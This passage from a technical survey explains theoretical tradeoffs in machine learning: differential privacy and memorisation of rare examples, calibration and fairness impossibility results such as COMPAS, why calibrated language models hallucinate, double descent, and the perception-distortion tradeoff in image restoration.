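The privacy term is larger only when p exceeds ε²n. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2020) gives fast algorithms that reach these rates and calls privacy "free" under mild assumptions, meaning that the loss shrinks at the same rate with privacy as without it, though the loss itself may differ. The paper also confirms that the loss must rise once there are at least as many parameters as examples. The favourable results do not cover neural networks, which are not convex and often have more parameters than training examples.

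### Generating and identifying languages

Mehrotra and colleagues studied privacy in a simplified model of language learning. A language is an infinite set of strings. An adversary picks one language from a known list and reveals its strings one by one, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. A learner generates in the limit if, from some point on, it outputs only new strings from the language. It identifies in the limit if, from some point on, it always names the right language. The learner is private if replacing one revealed string barely changes the distribution of its whole sequence of outputs.

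Private generation is provably possible at every ε above zero for any list whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already proved the same result without privacy, so privacy doesn't reduce the range of languages a learner can eventually generate. But it can delay success. For some lists of k languages, a non-private learner needs only one string, while a private learner needs on the order of k/ε, or about 1,000 strings for 100 languages at ε = 0.1. The packing argument gives this bound because these lists allow nearly 2^k different right answers.

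Privacy can make identification impossible. Suppose the list consists of two languages, the even numbers and all whole numbers. An ordinary learner answers "even numbers" until an odd number appears, then switches for good. A private learner can't react so strongly to one odd number, and the adversary can space the odd numbers so far apart that the learner keeps returning to the wrong answer. Mehrotra and colleagues proved that private identification fails whenever two languages on the list share infinitely many strings and one has only finitely many strings that aren't in the other. Generation avoids the problem because an even number is a correct output in both languages.

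If the strings are random draws from the language, odd numbers keep arriving at a steady rate, and a noisy count of them is eventually enough to identify the language. Private identification is then possible for exactly the same lists of languages as ordinary identification. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (Li, Jiang and Han, 2026) studies how quickly the failure probability falls as the number of random samples grows. For identification, a fixed ε preserves any rate of decline slower than exponential. For generation, if certain facts about the languages are public, privacy with δ = 0 multiplies the exponential rate of decline by about ε at worst when ε is below 1. Some pairs of languages do cause that much slowdown, so a learner at ε = 0.1 may need about ten times as many strings for the same reliability.

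### Kinds of example that occur once

A single record can also be decisive in ordinary classification. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) models a dataset as a mixture of many kinds of example, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle. A few kinds are common and many are rare, a pattern called a long tail. In a Zipf distribution, for instance, the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. The learner can't infer a rare kind's label from the other kinds.

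A sample of n examples from such a mixture contains many singletons, each the only example of its kind. Some singletons come from kinds with a frequency of about 1/n, and learning the label of such a kind reduces the error on new data by about 1/n. Others come from kinds so rare that they will probably never appear again. Having seen each kind once, the learner can't tell which singletons are worth learning, so the most accurate strategy is to fit them all. If τ is the expected frequency of a kind that appeared exactly once, then

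expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ · (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

For 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds with Zipf frequencies, τ is about 0.47/n, and 17% of the examples are singletons. If there are ten equally likely labels, a model that guesses the singletons' labels gets 90% of them wrong. Guessing therefore adds 0.47 × 0.17 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, to the lowest achievable error of about 15%.

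To get a singleton right, the learner has to memorise its label, meaning that the model predicts that label much more often when the example is in the training data than when it is not. Differential privacy limits this difference. If a learner without the example could only guess among K equally likely labels, a private learner gets the singleton right with a probability of at most e^ε/K + δ. With ten labels and a negligible δ, that is 11% at ε = 0.1 and 27% at ε = 1. The limit reaches 100% at ε = 2.3, so with ten labels it does not establish any loss of accuracy at the weaker privacy levels common in deep learning.

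Strong privacy also limits accuracy on kinds with several examples. For a kind that appears m times, accuracy is at most about e^(mε)/K, where K is the number of labels. With ε = 0.1 and ten labels, the limit is about 20% for seven examples and reaches 100% only at about 23 examples.

These losses depend on the model's assumptions. If every kind is either common or far rarer than 1/n, ignoring the singletons barely reduces accuracy. If the rest of the data let a learner guess a singleton's label correctly half the time, the limit is e^ε/2, which reaches 100% at ε = 0.69. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how far such results extend to typical datasets.

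### Memorising irrelevant details

Accurate learning can require a model to memorise much more than labels. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, analysed a task in which each example is a string of d bits from one of many clusters. Each cluster fixes the bits at a few positions, and coin flips determine the rest. The learner must assign new strings to the right cluster. When it has only one example of a cluster, it can't tell the fixed bits from the random ones, so it must retain a large share of both to compare with new strings.

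With n examples and n equally common clusters, about 37% of the examples are singletons. Brown and colleagues proved that any learner close to the lowest achievable error must then retain an amount of information proportional to nd, the size of the whole dataset. Most of this information is irrelevant, and a learner that knew the fixed positions could use a far smaller model. Differential privacy limits how much information a model can hold about its training data, so it can force a higher error on such tasks. To avoid that error, private learners would need to memorise unique examples from small groups, the records that Brown and colleagues consider most likely to be sensitive.

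A second example from the same cluster greatly reduces the need to memorise, because the two strings agree on all the fixed bits but on only about half of the others. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) calculates how fast this need falls. With m examples of a cluster, a learner must memorise about d/4^m bits in this task and about d/m bits when the clusters are round clouds of points in d dimensions. For d = 10,000 and five examples, this is about 10 bits in the first case and 2,000 in the second, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Feldman and colleagues conclude that, for the round clouds, only more data can reduce memorisation without losing accuracy.

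### More data and new rare cases

The accuracy lost to differential privacy goes to zero as data accumulate, both for estimating a mean and for fitting a convex model with a fixed number of parameters. On long-tailed data, the loss depends on whether the added data include new kinds of examples. Feldman calculated this loss at ε = 1.8 for ten labels, with the frequencies of the kinds following a Zipf distribution.

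| Kinds | Examples | Lowest achievable error | Minimum error added by privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

Using five times as many examples of the same 5,000 kinds cuts the added error by more than half, but most of that gain disappears if the number of kinds also grows fivefold. With 500,000 examples of the original 5,000 kinds, the same formula gives an added error of less than one in a million. If the number of kinds always equals the number of examples, the formula gives an added error of 3.2 points at 50,000 examples and 2.3 points at 5 million.

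Privacy can also reduce accuracy more for one group than for another in the same dataset. Suppose 50,000 examples come from a large group and 10,000 from a small one, and each group has its own 5,000 kinds of example. Privacy then adds at least 1.5 points of error for the large group and 3.5 for the small one. Feldman suggests that a developer could even out the errors by using different privacy parameters for the two groups, if the gain in accuracy justifies the extra risk to privacy. Members of the smaller group would then have less protection.

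Changing the definition of privacy could reduce the accuracy lost on other predictions. PAC privacy sets the noise according to how much the output varies across possible datasets, so a prediction that is the same for all of them needs none. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) applies this definition to text. A prediction that depends on a single record varies, so it still needs noise.

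## Theorems on calibration, hallucination and fairness between groups

The most accurate classifier may not be robust, and a private learner can't always find it, but one model can always have both perfect calibration and the highest possible accuracy, whatever the distribution of the data. A model that gives the true probability of every label for every input is perfectly calibrated, and its top answer always matches that of the Bayes classifier, which is the most accurate possible. Calibration does conflict with equal error rates between groups and, in models that generate text, with avoiding false statements.

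### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster states the probability p for an event whose true probability is q. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on p, and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by stating what they believe, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

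The same algebra applies to the average score of many forecasts. Sort them into groups by stated probability, and let w be a group's share of all forecasts, p its stated probability and q the frequency with which the event happened. Summing over the groups,

Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² + Σ w·q(1 − q)

The first sum is the calibration error. The second is the refinement error, which is small when the event almost always or almost never happens within each group, so that the forecasts separate the two outcomes well. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) traces this split to a 1963 paper by Sanders. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended such splits to forecasts with more than two possible outcomes.

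In the town where it rains on 30% of days, half the days might be clear at dawn, with a 10% chance of rain, and the other half cloudy, with a 50% chance.

| Forecaster | Stated chance, clear dawn | Stated chance, cloudy dawn | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Informed | 10% | 50% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Overconfident | 0% | 80% | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

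The overconfident forecaster can tell the two kinds of day apart but still scores worse than the base-rate forecaster, whose calibrated forecasts don't distinguish them. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses a three-part version of the split that Murphy published in 1973, and shows that in general a forecast beats the base rate only if its resolution exceeds its calibration error. Resolution is the variance of the event's frequency across the groups, which is 0.04 here.

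Anyone with a record of the overconfident forecasts can correct them by replacing every 0% with 10% and every 80% with 50%. This removes the calibration error and leaves the refinement error at 0.17. *Calibeating* (2022) states that, in general, the refinement error is the lowest Brier score achievable by relabelling the groups. Forecasts can therefore always be calibrated without increasing their refinement error.

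The belief that lowering calibration error must raise refinement error comes from the formula for the Brier score, which adds the two. Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, note that earlier writers read a tradeoff into this formula, but that it follows only if the total error is constant. If the Brier score had to stay at 0.22, a lower calibration error would require a higher refinement error, but nothing keeps the total fixed.

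Some methods can still sacrifice one for the other. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues describe a cancer classifier whose "malignant" verdicts are right 70% of the time. Attaching a confidence of 70% to each of these verdicts makes them calibrated, but also erases the difference between clear and doubtful cases. This is like replacing the informed forecaster in the rain example with the base-rate one.

Training can create a similar conflict. Berta and colleagues found that calibration error and refinement error usually reach their lowest values at different moments in training, so a developer who stops when their total is lowest minimizes neither. They proved that the same happens in a simplified form of logistic regression as the developer varies the penalty on large parameters. They propose training for the lowest refinement error and correcting the calibration afterwards.

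### Rescaling a model's confidence

Temperature scaling is a common way to make that correction. A neural network gives each class k a score z_k, and the standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same positive number T:

probability of class k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T)

The developer picks the T that best fits a set of examples kept out of training. Suppose the scores for cat, dog and fox are 4, 2 and 1. With T = 1, the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. With T = 2, they are 63%, 23% and 14%. Dividing the scores by a positive number doesn't change their order, so the top answer is still "cat" and, as Guo and colleagues point out, the model's accuracy stays the same.

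A single number can't correct every kind of miscalibration, and a full correction sometimes requires changing the model's answer. If a model gives rain a 60% chance on days when it rains only 40% of the time, the calibrated forecast is 40% and the answer changes from "rain" to "dry". With two classes and known frequencies, such changes can only raise accuracy, because they happen only where the old answer was wrong more often than right. But developers have to estimate the frequencies from limited data, and Guo and colleagues found that methods that recalibrate each group of predictions separately tended to change answers and reduce accuracy.

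### Error rates in two groups

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings could be true and that, given the data, neither could be true without the other.

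The proof uses four quantities for each group. The base rate is the share of people who reoffend. Precision is the share of high-risk ratings that turn out to be right. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk, and the false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high risk. They always satisfy

false positive rate = base rate/(1 − base rate) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

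Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 20%, and the tool has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.3 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Reoffenders | 1,000 | 400 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 700 | 280 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 175 | 70 |
| Non-reoffenders | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

With a precision of 0.8, there is one wrong high-risk rating for every four right ones. Group A has more reoffenders, so it has more right ratings and therefore more wrong ones, spread over fewer people who do not reoffend. Giving group B the same false positive rate as group A, with the miss rate unchanged, would raise group B's wrong ratings from 70 to 280 and lower its precision to 0.5.

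In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If precision and miss rates were equal across the two groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which widened the gap.

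### Calibrated risk scores

Equal precision at one cutoff is not the same as calibration, because people above the cutoff may have higher scores on average in one group than in the other. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- the scores are calibrated within each group
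- people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups
- people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups

Let μ be a group's base rate, x the average score of its non-reoffenders and y that of its reoffenders. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in the whole group equals the base rate:

(1 − μ)x + μy = μ, so x = μ/(1 − μ) × (1 − y)

For base rates of 50% and 20%, this gives x = 1 − y in one group and x = (1 − y)/4 in the other. If x and y must be the same in both groups, the only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, so every reoffender gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0.

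The three conditions can therefore hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. When the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical, and the conditions can be met, for example, by giving everyone the base rate as a score, which is as uninformative here as it is in forecasting rain. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem covers every method of assigning scores, including human judgment.

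Tools that only rate people high or low risk can also avoid the tradeoff implied by Chouldechova's identity if their precision is 100%. The false positive rate is then zero in both groups, even if the tool misses some reoffenders. This works because equal precision, unlike calibration, puts no condition on the people rated low risk.

These theorems concern conflicts between definitions of fairness, and better prediction reduces those conflicts. If precision in the example rose from 0.8 to 0.98 with the same miss rate, the two groups' false positive rates would be 1.4% and 0.4%, a gap of about 1 percentage point instead of 13. The theorems don't establish how much accuracy a model loses when it must satisfy one of the definitions, but experiments on real data can measure that loss.

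### Choosing a criterion

One reply to the theorems is that nobody needs to satisfy every criterion at once. Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation, but they explain the appeal of each condition. If scores are not calibrated within groups, two people of different races can have the same score but different actual risks, which gives a judge a reason to treat them differently by race. If non-reoffenders in one group get higher scores than those in the other, they bear a burden that their own conduct does not explain. In 2016, Hardt and colleagues dropped calibration, which allowed them to equalise both error rates.

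Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one" and argues that the effect of unequal error rates depends on how people use the scores. If a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, non-reoffenders in group A serve 1.6 months more on average than those in group B, because their false positive rate is 13.1 percentage points higher. If a tool instead directs support to people at high risk, they may benefit from the rating, and equal precision may matter more.

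Choosing a single fairness criterion removes the conflict by reframing the problem, but the choice needs a moral argument. A court that finds both complaints convincing still can't satisfy both when the base rates differ between groups.

### Facts seen once

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text and generates text by drawing from this distribution. Its plausible but false statements are called hallucinations. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proved that a calibrated model must produce some hallucinations even when all its training data are true.

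They assume that each training document states at most one fact and that the facts are arbitrary, such as what a certain person had for lunch last Tuesday, so that the known facts give no clue to the others. False statements of this kind must far outnumber true ones. Calibration here concerns how often the model produces a statement, not how confident it sounds. Among all the statements that the model generates with a given probability, the average probability in real text must be the same. With n training documents and a probability of at least 99%,

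hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts/possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Facts that appear only once in the training data matter because they indicate how much the data lack. Such a fact would have been new if its document had come last. The documents are in random order, so if 20% of them state a fact that appears nowhere else, the next document has about a 20% chance of stating a new fact. A model can memorise the facts seen once, as in Feldman's analysis of rare examples, so they are not themselves the problem.

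A calibrated model must therefore give a total probability of roughly 20% or more to statements it has never seen. Nearly all of these statements are false, and the model can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. With a million documents and a million possible falsehoods for every fact, a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates at least 19.3% of the time.

Good calibration can produce wrong answers. For example, a model with no information about a person may give each of the 365 possible birthdays a probability of 1/365. This distribution represents the model's uncertainty exactly, but a date drawn from it is wrong 99.7% of the time.

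Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about facts that appear many times in the data, such as the titles of well-known books, or about facts that follow from rules, such as the results of arithmetic. These errors must have other causes, such as a model that is too small or a poor training method.

### Answering "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the bound to question-answering models whose training text sometimes contains the reply "I don't know". If there are 100 million training examples, 20% of them are the only ones to answer their question, and each question has 364 wrong answers, a calibrated model still errs at least 18% of the time. Being able to abstain does not help a model that replies "I don't know" only as often as that reply appears in its training text.

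But a model can abstain more often than that. Kalai and colleagues describe one that never hallucinates, because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". The theorem still holds, because this model is not calibrated in the required sense: its answers do not match the distribution of the training text. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which developers have trained only to match a body of text. The usual training objective pushes base models towards calibration, because whenever this kind of miscalibration remains, rescaling some probabilities would improve the fit.

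Giving up that kind of calibration doesn't require giving up accurate confidence. Suppose a test awards 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability c then expects

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is above zero only when c is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure expects to lose a point by answering and should abstain. At t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point, and the same model should answer. To choose well at every t, it needs to know how likely it is to be right, which is calibration in the ordinary sense.

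A tradeoff remains between making fewer errors and answering more questions. A model that abstains whenever it is less than 90% sure will withhold many answers that would have been right. Under ordinary accuracy, an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer, so guessing never has a lower expected score than saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

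Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the bound by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. For simple models trained on 10,000 statements about films, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50% as the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%. The models also became less calibrated, which is why their hallucination rates could stay below the share of facts seen once. Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy.

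### Statements outside the training data

Miscalibration alone does not prevent hallucination. A model that keeps repeating one invented fact is badly calibrated and hallucinates constantly. *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) identifies a simpler cause within Kalai and Vempala's framework: the model innovates, meaning that it gives some probability to statements outside its training data. A model that never innovates can't hallucinate, since everything in the data is true.

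They also proved that a model that does innovate almost certainly hallucinates. Suppose there are at most K true facts and U unseen statements, all equally likely to be true given the data. Each unseen statement then has at most a K/U probability of being true. If K/U is one in a million, there is at least a 99% chance that at least 99.99% of the probability the model gives to unseen statements falls on false ones.

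More training data can leave fewer facts unseen, but this bound does not weaken as the data grow, so a model that keeps making new statements of this kind will keep making false ones. A model can avoid this by repeating known facts and otherwise abstaining, provided that "I don't know" counts as one of the statements in the data.

The result depends on the assumption that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true. A model that has learned to add can correctly state a sum it has never seen. The learners studied by Kleinberg and Mullainathan eventually produce only valid new strings because each language on their list has a structure they can use. Das and Srivastava suggest that checking a model's new statements and retraining it on the results could similarly reduce hallucination while still letting it produce new statements.

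## Model size and overfitting, and realism in image restoration

Experiments have shown that large models do not always overfit. A model overfits when it fits accidental details of its training examples and so predicts new cases badly. Students of statistics have long learned that a model can be too small, but also that one that is too large will overfit. That claim started from a sum of errors, as did some writers' conclusion that lowering one of the two errors in the Brier score must raise the other. The less famous tradeoff between accuracy and realism in restored images is a theorem.

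### Bias and variance

Suppose a model predicts a quantity y from an input x, and y equals f(x) plus random noise with mean zero and variance σ². Training on different random samples produces different models. Averaged over those samples and the noise, at any given x,

expected squared error = bias² + variance + σ²

Bias is the gap between the models' average prediction and f(x), and variance is how widely their predictions scatter around that average. If f(x) is 10 and half the training samples lead to a prediction of 11 and the other half to 13, the bias is 2 and the variance is 1. With a noise variance of 3, the expected squared error is 2² + 1 + 3 = 8.

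The bias-variance equation is an identity that holds for every way of training a model, and it doesn't determine how bias or variance changes with model size. The textbook argument adds the assumption that larger models have less bias and more variance. Under that assumption, test error falls and then rises as models grow, in a U shape. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) cites a standard textbook's warning that a model with no errors on its training examples has overfitted them and will usually predict new cases badly.

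Linear regression provides an exact example. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sets out a formula by Hastie and colleagues for regression with many examples n and many features p, where the features are independent and have equal variance. If the noise variance is 1 and the squares of the true coefficients add up to 4, the expected error beyond the noise is

p/(n − p) when p < n

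4(1 − n/p) + n/(p − n) when p > n

When p exceeds n, many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly, and the formula applies if the developer picks the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

| Features per example, p/n | Bias² | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.36 | 10 | 10.36 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 0.11 | 3.71 |

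The error grows without limit as p approaches n. Once p exceeds n, the variance falls and the bias rises, the reverse of the textbook pattern. The terms still add up to the error in every row. The largest models are not the best here, and Zhao warns against concluding from such curves that larger models always predict better.

### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues coined the term "double descent" for test error that falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as a model grows. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the pattern to some three decades earlier. In Belkin and colleagues' main experiment, the model passed each of 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST through N fixed random functions and fitted only the weights used to combine the results. If several sets of weights fitted perfectly, it used the set with the smallest norm. Test error followed a U while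 N was below 10,000. The error peaked at N = 10,000, where the model could only just fit every training example and its classifications of new digits were worthless. With more functions, the error fell below the lowest point of the U.

A small neural network trained on 4,000 digits behaved similarly. Its error peaked at about 50 hidden units, which gives a network of this design about 40,000 parameters, or one for each combination of training example and class.

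Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to smoothness. A larger model can fit the same data exactly in more ways, and some of those fits are smoother than any a smaller model can produce. When they fitted ten data points with one input variable, a scaled measure of coefficient size was about 695 with 40 random features and about 159 with 4,000. Both curves passed through all ten points, but the larger model's was smoother.

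Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the pattern in modern networks. They trained versions of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, from very narrow up to the usual width, for 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10 with 15% of the images deliberately mislabeled. Test error peaked at the width where the networks could barely fit all the labels, then fell as the networks got wider. With correct labels, the peak flattened into a plateau on CIFAR-10 but remained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Adversarial training produced a clear peak in robust error even with correct labels.

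They argue that a network at the threshold has essentially one way to fit the data, so forcing it to fit a few wrong labels distorts its answers everywhere. They therefore measured complexity by the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly, which depends on training time as well as model size. As this measure predicts, the test error of a large network could fall, rise and fall again during a single training run. More data could also hurt performance by moving a model from well past the threshold to just at it. For example, some translation models did worse with 18,000 training examples than with 4,000.

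Developers seldom see the peak in practice. According to OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the same work, the peak appears when developers use neither regularization (such as a penalty on large parameters) nor early stopping, which ends training before the model has fully fitted the data. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that the peak is also generally absent from studies of how language models improve with size.

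### The dispute over complexity

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, objected that the experiments had changed two things in turn and plotted them on one axis. Belkin and colleagues had also tested decision trees, which sort examples into groups called leaves. They first added leaves to a single tree and then, when it could grow no further, averaged more and more trees. Curth and colleagues varied the two separately. As they added leaves, test error either fell steadily or fell and then rose. As they added trees, it only fell. They could move or remove the peak in test error by changing when they switched from adding leaves to adding trees.

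They found a similar switch in linear regression. With n examples and more than n features, choosing the smallest coefficients that fit the data is equivalent to condensing the features into n combinations and fitting one coefficient to each. Extra features improve the combinations, but the number of fitted coefficients stays at n.

Curth and colleagues then replaced the parameter count with an effective number of parameters. All the models they studied predict by taking a weighted sum of the training labels, so they defined

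effective parameters = n × average over inputs of (sum of squared weights)

With 10,000 examples, a model that copies the label of the nearest example has 10,000 effective parameters, and one that averages the five nearest labels has 2,000. In double descent experiments, this number, calculated on test inputs, stopped rising where the second descent began, and test error plotted against it formed a U-shaped curve again. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) extended the measure to small neural networks that told cats from dogs. Past the threshold, larger networks used fewer effective parameters on test images, though not on training images.

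Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, reply that this measure could never have shown double descent, because it implicitly defines complexity through the error on new data. Their criticism has merit. Jeffares and colleagues point out that the calculation needs no test labels, but for fixed weights, σ² times the sum of the squared weights is exactly the variance term in the decomposition. The new horizontal axis therefore comes close to measuring one component of the error plotted on the vertical axis.

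Allerbo and Schön instead compare the features that a model computes for different inputs. If the features are nearly the same for every input, the model can draw few distinctions and counts as simple. On this measure, double descent persists for random features and for forests of decision trees, but disappears for neural networks and for boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Wide networks are less complex than some narrower ones. Allerbo and Schön also suspect that the neural network result on MNIST came from the experiment's design, because Belkin and colleagues started small networks from trained weights and large ones from random weights, and the second descent began exactly at the size where they switched. But when Allerbo and Schön trained networks of every size from random weights on CIFAR-10, test error still showed double descent as the number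 of hidden units increased.

Measuring complexity by the size of the weights gives a third result. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, analysed linear and random-feature models and found no double descent with this measure. But two models can have weights of the same size even if one has more parameters than training examples and the other has fewer. The model with more parameters then has the lower error, which the size of the weights alone can't explain. Wang and colleagues don't claim it is the best measure of complexity.

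The dispute is about which measure of model complexity to plot test error against. Nobody disputes that test error can peak and then fall as a developer keeps adding parameters, which refutes the claim that error must rise once a model can fit its training data. A U-shaped curve against some other measure of complexity may still be a useful description, but it gives no reason to avoid large models.

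The older claim holds up better under an older definition of error. Curth and colleagues note that statisticians originally tested predictions at the training inputs, with newly drawn noise. A model that fits the training data perfectly repeats the old noise at each of those inputs, so its expected squared error is 2σ² however many parameters it has, and a second descent is impossible.

### Accurate images and realistic images

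Image restoration means estimating an original picture from a noisy, blurred or shrunken copy. One goal is low distortion, a small average difference between the restored picture and the original. Another is realism, which Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, define as a small distance between the distribution of restored pictures and that of real ones. If the distributions are identical, even an ideal observer can do no better than chance at telling restored pictures from real ones.

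The most accurate estimate often looks unrealistic. To minimise squared error, an algorithm must output the average of all the originals that could have produced the damaged copy, and an average of sharp pictures is blurry. Choosing the most probable original avoids blur, but the outputs can still be distributed differently from the originals. Suppose a signal is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%, and the noise has variance 1. The most probable original is then always −1 or 1, so the algorithm never outputs 0, even though a fifth of the signals are 0.

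Blau and Michaeli studied how realistic an algorithm's output can be when its average distortion is at most D. They proved that the smallest achievable distance from real pictures never rises as D increases, and that its curve is convex if the measure of distance is convex, as the common ones are. The curve is convex because an algorithm that picks at random between two others has the average of their distortions, and its output is at most their average distance from real pictures. A convex curve that falls to zero keeps falling until it gets there, so full realism requires extra distortion unless some algorithm with the lowest possible distortion is already perfectly realistic.

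The theorem holds for any measure of distortion, though researchers had often blamed the conflict on crude measures and looked for better ones. Some measures avoid it in particular cases. For example, if the signal is always −1 or 1, with equal probability, choosing the most probable original gives estimates with the right distribution. But Blau and Michaeli proved that, when the original can't be recovered exactly and the least distorted estimate is unique, some arbitrarily small change to the problem gives that estimate the wrong distribution.

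A single number with added noise shows the size of the conflict between accuracy and realism. Let the signal X and the noise N be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose an algorithm receives only Y = X + N. The estimate of X with the lowest mean squared error is Y/2. Its error is (X − N)/2, which has a mean square of (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The variance of Y/2 is also 0.5, half the variance of X, so the estimates cluster too closely around zero to look like real signals.

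Now require the estimate Z to have the same distribution as X. Both have variance 1, so

mean squared error = E[(X − Z)²] = 2 − 2·E[XZ]

Since Z can depend on X only through Y, E[XZ] equals E[(Y/2)·Z]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the product of the standard deviations of Y/2 and Z, √0.5 × 1 = 0.707. The error is therefore at least 2 − 1.414 = 0.586, and Y/√2 achieves this minimum. Blau and Michaeli worked through this example only for estimates proportional to Y, but the inequality applies to every estimate.

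| Estimate | Mean squared error | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Y/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y/√2 | 0.586 | 1 |
| Random draw from the signals that fit Y, by probability | 1 | 1 |
| Random draw that ignores Y | 2 | 1 |

As the third row illustrates, perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum squared error. Given Y, the drawn signal and the true one are independent and have the same distribution. Each therefore differs from their shared average by the minimum squared error, and the two errors add.

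Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 algorithms that enlarge photographs fourfold. On each of six distortion measures, no algorithm had both the lowest distortion and the highest realism, and the most realistic had nearly twice the squared error of the most accurate. The theorem, unlike these 16 results or the U-shaped curves of small models, covers every algorithm, including one that knows the exact distributions of pictures and noise. Larger networks and more training data therefore can't overcome the limit. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes an extension to compression, where the number of bits available becomes a third quantity in the tradeoff.

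A better measurement reduces the conflict. If the noise variance in the example falls from 1 to 0.01, the minimum error is 0.00990, or 0.00993 if the estimate must be perfectly realistic. The extra error that realism requires drops from 17% to about 0.25%.

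## Experiments and benchmarks on robust image classifiers

The theorems on robustness leave open three possible reasons why robust image classifiers are less accurate on clean images: overlap between the classes, too few training examples, or unsuitable models and training methods. Researchers can vary the data, the network and the training method to see whether the loss of clean accuracy shrinks, but experiments can't rule out overlap.

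### Training on the worst change

Adversarial training looks for the model parameters θ that minimise

average over training images of [ max over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where x is an image, y its label and δ any change the adversary may make. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with a search before each update of the parameters.

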